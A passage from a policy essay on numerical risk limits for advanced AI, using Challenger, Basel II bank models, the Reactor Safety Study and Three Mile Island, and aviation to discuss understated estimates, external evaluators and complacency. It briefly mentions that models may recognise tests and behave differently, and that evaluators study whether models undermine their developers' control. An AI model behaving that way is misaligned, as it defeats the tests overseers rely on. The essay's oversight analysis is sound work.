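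Four of the five methods exploit a vaguely written limit. A regulator can prevent them by specifying the total risk, the harm, the period and the baseline. No wording can prevent the fifth, which is to use optimistic inputs. Developers can also game limits on ability, as Jared Kaplan warned about perplexity.

### One shuttle a day for 300 years

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to its report, describes an enormous disagreement within NASA about the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. Working engineers estimated around 1 in 100 per flight, while managers estimated as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman calculated that if the managers were right, NASA could launch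 a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

NASA lost Challenger on the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of losing a shuttle within 25 flights was about 1 in 4,000 by the managers' figure and about 22% by the engineers'. When the shuttles retired in 2011, they had flown 135 times and NASA had lost two, or about one in every 68 flights.

The managers had good evidence against their figure. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought the failure rate might be perhaps 1 in 50 for mature rockets, and slightly below 1 in 100 with extreme care. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials seem to have reported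 the risk they were willing to accept as if it were an estimate of the actual risk.

NASA also loosened its standards when the evidence was inconvenient. It started with an aviation rule that two sample engines must run without failure for twice as long as the engine they certify. The FAA counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure. After cracks appeared in many of the shuttle's blades, NASA dropped the doubling and allowed blades to run for as long as the blade that cracked soonest had. Defenders of the engine then argued that only a completely broken blade should count, a definition under which no engine had ever failed. Feynman accepted that cracks might grow slowly enough for the engines to be safe, but he doubted that anyone knew.

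He thought the managers might have given their figure to assure the government of success and keep its funding, or might have sincerely believed it because they communicated so badly with their own engineers. Penalties for lying would not correct a figure that managers sincerely believed.

Challenger is imperfect evidence about numerical limits, because NASA did not use one to decide whether a shuttle could fly. Officials said they relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities, and their standards slipped anyway. The episode shows that people under pressure will understate risk even without a numerical limit to meet. Giving numbers did at least reveal that the engineers and the managers differed by a factor of a thousand, which nobody would have known if both had called the shuttle "reasonably safe".

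### Banks that rated their own borrowers

A study of German banks examines a situation much closer to that of an AI developer with a risk limit. Banks have to fund part of their lending with their shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs the losses when borrowers don't repay. Capital is expensive, so banks prefer to hold less of it. In 2007 Germany introduced Basel II, an international standard that let banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it. A lower estimate reduced the amount of capital the bank needed.

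Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the German central bank's records of individual loans to check whether banks' estimates of default risk were accurate. Only the largest banks adopted the new method, in which these estimates determine how much capital a bank needs, and they moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. A firm could therefore have loans from two such banks in the same year, with the estimate of its default risk affecting required capital at only one of them. Because both banks were estimating the same firm's risk, a consistent difference between their estimates probably came from the incentive to reduce required capital.

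The banks' estimates of default risk were 22% to 29% lower when they determined how much capital a bank had to hold. If a bank with nothing to gain put a firm's risk of default at 1%, a bank that gained from a low figure would typically put it between 0.71% and 0.78%. This reduced the capital required by 12.5% to 17.5%. Yet the banks charged similar or higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew the loans were no safer. Banks that were short of capital, and so had the most to gain, understated the risk more.

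Behn and colleagues also compared the banks' estimates with actual default rates. If the banks had used the actual rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, or 76% more than they held. The reform was meant to make banks safer, but it helped the largest ones expand with too little capital to protect against losses. Banks that adopted the new method increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept the old one.

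The banks' models were least accurate for loans made after the rules changed, and the banks don't seem to have simply lowered the estimates for their existing borrowers. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have a reason to target it. Similarly, a test score that predicted danger well for older AI models may predict it badly for models whose developers knew which score would delay a release.

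Supervisors had approved the banks' models, and every year the banks could compare their estimates with real defaults. AI developers would be estimating the probability of catastrophes that have never happened, so they could understate the risk by much more than 29% before anyone noticed.

A bank gained from every reduction in its risk estimates, but a company facing a fixed limit gains only if the reduction takes its estimate below the limit. A developer with an honest estimate of 1 in a million has no reason to understate it if the limit is 1 in 10,000. A 29% understatement would get a company under the limit only if its true risk was less than about 41% above it. Regulators should therefore look most closely at estimates that fall just below the limit.

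Behn and colleagues mention an argument that simpler rules can work better than sophisticated ones when regulators can't easily detect cheating. That argument favours capability thresholds, since outsiders can repeat a test more easily than they can check a long chain of probabilities. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that models may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

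### Letting outsiders in

The most obvious remedy is to have someone else check the estimate. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic had more control over an earlier review. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, the company could veto the whole review, though it removed nothing.

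METR has already caught problems that a company would be unlikely to find in its own work. For its February report, Anthropic surveyed staff about how they used its models. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small to support a rating of "very low", although it agreed with the rating based on other evidence.

In a later case, Anthropic's estimate fell just below its threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In August the company told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor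 of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement agreed with its best estimate, so it wasn't false. But it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold, which readers most needed to know. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's later findings that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

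The public can't check who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers speed up. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had removed evidence, and list what it could and couldn't discuss. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* studied the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In that report, by contrast, removed information mattered to the conclusions in only a few places, which the report identifies.

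Anthropic has a fair reason for the secrecy, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research could make the race more dangerous. But readers then have to trust the evaluator instead of the company, so the evaluator's independence matters more. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Gyges points out that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, that METR shares a building with some of them, and that Anthropic could end METR's access at any time.

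OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four outside organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of its models.

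Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms Apollo accepted. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

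Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics told NPR that the programme falls well short of that. Assessors need to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee it hasn't approved in advance, and none can read the company's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said such conversations "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

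These programmes make it harder for a company to hide an optimistic assumption, and METR's record shows that evaluators will publicly disagree with a company. But the companies choose the evaluators and set the terms. Amodei has compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers and don't need the bank's permission to stay. Even with those powers, German supervisors approved bank models that turned out to understate risk. Evaluators would be a stronger check if a regulator appointed them and companies couldn't dismiss them.

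### One assessor for each step

Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate among several people. For a biological attack, different assessors could each estimate how much a model helps with one step: forming the idea, acquiring the materials, growing the pathogen, preparing it or releasing it.

Using a separate assessor for each probability prevents any of them from aiming for a particular overall result. Suppose the honest result, the product of five probabilities, is five times the limit. One analyst who controls all five can cut each by 28% and pass. Five separate assessors who want to please the company don't know how large a cut it needs. If each cautiously lowers their estimate by 10%, the result falls by only 41% and the company still fails.

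But whoever designs the chain can still leave out a path to catastrophe, and assessors who work separately can easily forget that each step depends on the ones before it.

Publishing the assumptions would let outsiders correct some of these mistakes. If a company reports only that its risk is 1 in 12,000, a critic can do little more than disagree. If it also reports that it expects 15 groups to try to get past its safeguards and 1% of them to succeed, a criminologist can challenge the first number, a security researcher can challenge the second, and anyone can recalculate the result. Companies will want to withhold details that would help attackers or competitors, but they could still publish the probabilities and show the technical reasons for them only to appointed evaluators.

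### Paying for bad forecasts

Regulators could also fine companies whose forecasts turn out badly. One standard method takes the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting a disaster as 1 and no disaster as 0, and makes the fine proportional to the square of that gap. A company then pays least on average if it reports what it really believes. If it believes the probability is *p* but reports *r*, its average fine rises by

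maximum fine × (*p* − *r*)²

With a maximum fine of $1 billion, a company that believes the risk is 5% but reports 1% can expect to pay an extra $1.6 million. That amount is a useful deterrent if the fine applies to many forecasts a year. But a company that believes the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 and reports 1 in 100,000 can expect to pay only $980 extra, and no company would delay a product worth billions to save that. A much larger fine wouldn't help, because after a catastrophe the company might be bankrupt and its regulator might not exist.

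Fines could work for the steps that people can observe. Suppose a company claims that only 1% of attempts to get past its safeguards succeed. The regulator hires testers to make 100 attempts, and five succeed. If the claim were true, five or more successes would happen about one time in 300. The regulator can fine the company for the claim and recalculate the whole risk with the higher figure within a few weeks, without waiting for a disaster. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm, which would allow similar checks on other steps.

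### A second estimate

Koessler and colleagues think regulators may need to produce their own risk estimates, because companies have a strong incentive to report low ones. That would take a lot of money and expertise, although governments already have intelligence that companies lack. Regulators could also require companies to explain their reasoning in a safety case, and would then have to redo only the doubtful parts.

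A regulator without the staff to make a full estimate for every AI model could borrow an idea from banking. The international rules that followed Basel II still let banks use their own risk models but limit how much they can benefit from doing so. Once the rules fully apply, the risk total that determines a bank's required capital can't be less than 72.5% of the total under the regulator's standard method.

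An AI regulator could likewise publish a default risk estimate for each level of model ability and let developers argue it down by at most a factor of ten. If the default for a model is 1 in 500 and its developer calculates 1 in 50,000, the regulator would compare 1 in 5,000 with the limit. This would restrict how much a developer could gain from an optimistic estimate. The drawback is that a developer whose safeguards really cut the risk a hundredfold would get credit for only a tenfold reduction, unless the regulator's own tests confirmed the rest.

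## Would a stated limit make people complacent?

A developer could estimate its risk honestly, meet the limit and then become complacent. The history of nuclear power gives this concern some support. In 1975 an official American study presented the risk from reactors with far more confidence than the data allowed, and less than four years later a reactor partly melted down. But the regulator had no numerical limit at the time, so the episode is better evidence against overconfident estimates than against limits.

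### Three ways to stop worrying

People who fear complacency make three separate claims, and each needs different evidence.

One worry is that a limit becomes a target. Once the town's engineer has brought the bridge's risk below 1 in 1,000 a year, she may see no reason to reduce it further. If this happens often, the risks in a regulated industry should bunch just below the limit. Death rates in British workplaces are mostly far below the limits, but British employers also have a legal duty to keep reducing risk. American nuclear power fits the pattern better. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, describes a research programme that the industry launched in 1981. By 1984 the companies behind it were arguing against new rules on severe accidents, partly on the grounds that the risks were much smaller than the levels in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) interim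 safety goals. They may have been right about the risk, but they were using the goals as a reason not to reduce it further.

Another claim is that a precise number hides ignorance and value judgements. "1 in 8,000" looks like a measurement even when it comes from a series of guesses. Researchers could test this by showing people the same estimate with and without its uncertainty range and asking how much they would bet on it. Historians can check whether officials who quoted a number also mentioned the doubts about it.

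The remaining claim is that once a government announces that a 1 in a million chance of disaster is acceptable, the danger seems settled, and people may stop planning for it or studying it. To support this, we would need to see planning and research shrink after the announcement, and by more than they do for similar dangers without an official limit. That comparison is hard to make, because governments tend to set limits for the dangers they already study most.

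### Four of a kind, twice

For years, American officials had wanted a reassuring estimate of how likely a reactor accident was. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published alarming estimates of the damage an accident could do, but it had no reliable probability to go with them. Some experts refused to suggest one because they thought it would encourage the belief that anyone could know it.

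A 1965 update found even worse damage, because reactors had grown. A contractor then put the chance of a catastrophic accident at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion per year. At the lower probability, a reactor would run for an average of about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. According to Bartel, the commission recognised that such numbers were impossibly optimistic and left the update unpublished.

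In 1972, under pressure from Congress, the commission began a much larger study led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT. More than 50 people spent three years tracing the paths to a meltdown and estimating the probability of each. In 1974 the commission's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, gave Congress the first results. She compared the likelihood of a major accident to that of drawing four of a kind at poker twice, which is about 1 in 17 million for two successive five-card deals. But poker odds can be calculated exactly, and Rasmussen's team had too little data for many of its inputs.

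The NRC, which had taken over regulation, published the final *Reactor Safety Study* in October 1975. In its press release, the NRC put the chance that someone living near a plant would die in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion per year, and said nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. Hendrie (1979) quoted the release to Congress as the NRC's chairman.

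The study's estimate for a core meltdown was much less reassuring, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. For the 72 reactors operating in America by 1979, that comes to one meltdown every 280 years, or a 1 in 28 chance per decade. Officials chose to publicise the other, more reassuring figure. The two are consistent because, by the study's estimates, most meltdowns would do little harm outside the plant.

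After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) couldn't tell whether the study's probability of a meltdown was too high or too low. They were certain that its margins of error were too narrow, but wrote, "We cannot say by how much." The study's analysts had lacked data, used some wrong statistical methods and struggled with failures that share a cause, such as two pumps that break because a worker serviced both incorrectly.

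Lewis and colleagues were harshest about the study's executive summary, by far its most widely read part. They thought it underemphasized the uncertainty and didn't show how bad an accident could be. They also found that people had misused the study to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable.

On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings. It withdrew any endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable, though it still supported wider use of the methods. This is strong evidence that a precise number can hide ignorance, since the public learned of the doubts only after outside reviewers had worked for more than a year and the NRC had issued a retraction.

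### Ten weeks later

On 28 March 1979, several water pumps stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor and stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had closed. The operators didn't realise the reactor was losing cooling water, and they shut off pumps it needed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that mechanical faults had started the accident and human errors had made it much worse. Part of the core melted, but little radiation escaped.

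The study had ranked small leaks and operators' mistakes as greater risks than the large pipe breaks that worried regulators. The accident restored the study's reputation, according to Thomas Wellock's short history for the NRC, *The Reactor Safety Study*.

This success is easy to exaggerate. Rasmussen's team had studied a different make of reactor and had not foreseen that operators would misread an instrument and turn off the pumps they needed. A forum post, *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, points out that the study made a huge number of small predictions. Anyone who knows how the accident happened will naturally notice the ones that came true.

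Hindsight can't be the whole explanation, though, because six months before the accident Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules did not adequately reflect the same findings about small leaks and human error. Officials had publicised the unreliable total and neglected the useful ranking of dangers. The study had also identified a complete loss of electrical power as an important danger, but the NRC didn't issue a rule about it until 1988.

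The presidential commission thought preventing another such accident would require fundamental changes, "above all" in the attitudes of the NRC and the industry. The NRC warned operators against "a mind-set that future accidents are impossible", in a report quoted in Time's *Energy*. The 1975 summary may have encouraged that mind-set, but years of running reactors without a disaster could have done so too. A numerical limit can't have caused it, because the NRC had none. NASA had none either when its managers persuaded themselves to launch Challenger.

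### Why aviation's figures hold up

In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), the sociologist John Downer argues that we should trust reliability figures for aircraft much more than similar figures for reactors. He notes that no test can confirm that an aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours, so engineers test its parts separately and multiply the results.

But real parts often fail together, and tests never match real conditions exactly. For example, regulators check that a jet engine can survive bird strikes by firing freshly killed birds into it from a cannon, and experts still disagree about which birds to use, how many and at what speed. Most airliners have still turned out to be about as reliable as the calculations predicted, even though so many doubtful steps gave good reason to distrust a figure of one in a billion.

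Downer argues that the figures really come from experience. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, so the record of older airliners is a good guide to new ones. They also investigate crashes thoroughly and fix the faults they find. After two de Havilland Comets broke up in the 1950s, investigators found that the corners of the rectangular windows had encouraged cracks, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

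Concorde's design differed radically from earlier ones. It made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, in 2000, which Downer considers a record about ten times worse than that of conventional airliners. One crash is weak evidence, since an aircraft that crashes once in a million flights would have a 5% chance of crashing within 50,000. Still, British regulators first worked out the one-in-a-billion limit for Concorde.

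Passengers stay safe only while manufacturers keep up the habits that produced the good safety record. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, although the official risk limit was as strict as before. Downer, in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, found it ominous that such a simple, preventable error could endanger an airliner.

Reactors lack aviation's advantages. Only about 400 were operating in 2011, and their designs varied widely. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, experts said the accidents revealed little about other reactors because the designs were too different. Downer replies that if accidents at different reactors don't count as evidence, years of safe operation at different reactors shouldn't count either.

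He also argues that the 1975 study ended earlier studies' scrutiny of how much damage a disaster could do, because it seemed to prove that disasters were too improbable to matter. American evacuation planners came to assume that leaks would be small, and at the time of Fukushima the NRC's fallout models extended only 50 miles.

This is the best available support for the claim about official acceptance, but Downer overstates it. Lewis and colleagues credited the same study with the first systematic calculations of delayed cancers, contaminated land and other long-term harm. Anyone who read past the report's summary could find those results.

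Robert Budnitz, a member of Lewis's review group who later ran the NRC's research office, defends the study more strongly. Bartel quotes him as saying that, 40 years on, it had missed no important accident sequences and its frequencies were "more or less right". In 1990 the NRC published a new study that used 15 more years of data and found similar but somewhat lower risks. But a second set of calculations can't confirm the first in the way that millions of flights can confirm an estimate of crash risk, and large meltdowns have happened worldwide at about five times the rate that Rasmussen's team estimated.

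Other defenders appeal to results. The historian Edward Constant, whom Downer quotes, observes that "most of our stuff works most of the time". That is a good answer to general doubts about engineering, but something that works "most of the time" could still fail far more often than one time in a billion.

A better defence doesn't require the total to be accurate. David Okrent, who advised American regulators on reactor safety, said that "if you're not [pursuing safety] cost-effectively, you're killing people", as quoted in a *Book Review* of Wellock's history of nuclear risk. Regulators who put their effort into large pipe breaks have less left for small leaks, and they need some estimate of each risk to divide their effort sensibly.

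AI developers have even less experience to draw on than reactor builders did, and they make each new model more capable than the last. Their estimates can help them decide which danger to tackle first, but an estimate of 1 in a million for the total risk deserves much less trust than the same estimate for an airliner.

### Keeping people alert

A duty to keep reducing risk even when it is already below the limit is the most direct way to stop the limit from becoming a target. Britain's ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") rule works this way, and *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* quotes American dam guidelines that now apply the same duty at every level of risk.

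The duty is less useful when the risk estimate is wrong. Suppose an AI company puts the yearly chance that its model helps someone kill a million people at 1 in a million. A safeguard that halves this risk would prevent half an expected death a year, which is worth $5 million if a life is valued at $10 million. If the safeguard costs $100 million a year, the company can reject it as grossly disproportionate. But if the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the safeguard is worth $500 million a year. Regulators should therefore also require some safeguards as good practice, whatever the company's estimate.

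Publishing a range makes the uncertainty in an estimate easier to see. In 1979 the NRC ordered its staff not to use the study's overall results to compare reactors with other dangers unless they also showed the wide range of uncertainty, as Hendrie told Congress. In the invented chain for a biological attack, the best estimate was 1 in 100,000 and the high estimate was 1 in 1,200. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, a company that published only the best estimate would appear to be at a tenth of the limit, even though the high estimate is about eight times the limit.

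However, a range can be as overconfident as a single figure, as the 1975 study showed. It also doesn't include dangers that the analysts left out. Lewis and colleagues thought it impossible in principle to list every path to a meltdown, and they doubted the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. A developer should publish its estimate with a list of what it omits.

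Limits and estimates both go out of date. Experts at the AI Action Summit wanted the thresholds for dangerous AI abilities reassessed regularly, according to the OECD's summary. Without a fixed date for review, people tend to keep using old numbers. The NRC defined its health objectives as a fraction of Americans' everyday risks, but *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* notes that people still cite the amounts calculated from 1980s death rates.

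An expiry date on a risk estimate is useful only if the company cannot carry on as before once the date passes. If an estimate expired after six months, and the company then had to withdraw the model or complete a new assessment, it would have a strong reason to re-examine the risk. The risk limit should last longer than the estimate, because every review of the limit is also an opportunity to loosen it.

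Some warnings need action before the next scheduled review. In September 1977, 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. Operators cut off emergency cooling water too soon, but the reactor was at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer urged colleagues to send operators clearer instructions, but the company had not done so when the operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake.

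If such a near miss had automatically reopened the risk assessment, the accident might not have happened. For an AI developer, the trigger could be someone getting past a safeguard that the risk estimate assumed would hold. An outside body should decide whether an event counts, because the developer has an interest in calling it minor.

### Would "low risk" be safer?

Most AI companies describe the risk they accept in words such as "low" or "acceptable". Words avoid false precision, but people interpret them very differently. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how the public understands such terms. Individuals took "rare" to mean anything from 0 to 80%, with an average of about 10%. European guidelines for medicine leaflets use "rare" for side effects that occur in 1 in 10,000 to 1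 in 1,000 patients, so the average reader overestimated the risk at least a hundredfold. The guidelines use "common" for a chance of 1% to 10%, but readers' average was about 59%.

These results suggest that vague words could make the public less complacent than numbers do, since most people imagined a greater danger than the experts intended. But vagueness is a poor way to keep people alert, because it could frighten patients away from medicines they need, and readers who take "rare" to mean almost never would still be complacent. The studies also concerned illnesses and side effects, not catastrophes, so they can't show how people would interpret an AI company's rating of "low".

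*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found in an experiment with 1,202 people that numbers, with or without words, conveyed probabilities better than words alone. Most people also seem to want numbers. Andreadis and colleagues found that majorities in 10 of 12 groups preferred them, alone or with words.

Very small probabilities still need a comparison, because without one people barely distinguish 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million. Ray's comparison to poker hands was a bad choice because poker odds are exact. An honest comparison for an uncertain risk might place it between the yearly risks of dying by lightning and dying in traffic, which differ by a factor of a thousand on the British regulator's figures.

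The word "low" can also hide a value judgement more fully than a number does. If the town's engineer tells the council that the bridge's risk of collapse is low, she has largely decided for them that it is acceptable. They would still have to decide that themselves if she reported a 1 in 5,000 chance of collapse.

Before 1975, nuclear regulators relied on words rather than numbers, and this did not keep them alert. Designers had to protect reactors against every "credible" accident, and engineers judged what was credible without calculating probabilities. The importance of small leaks became clear only when Rasmussen's team estimated how likely they were. Numbers also made it easier to spot an absurd claim. In 1965, officials could see that a contractor's figure of 1 in 10 million billion was unbelievable, but they might have published it if the contractor had written "extremely unlikely"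 instead.
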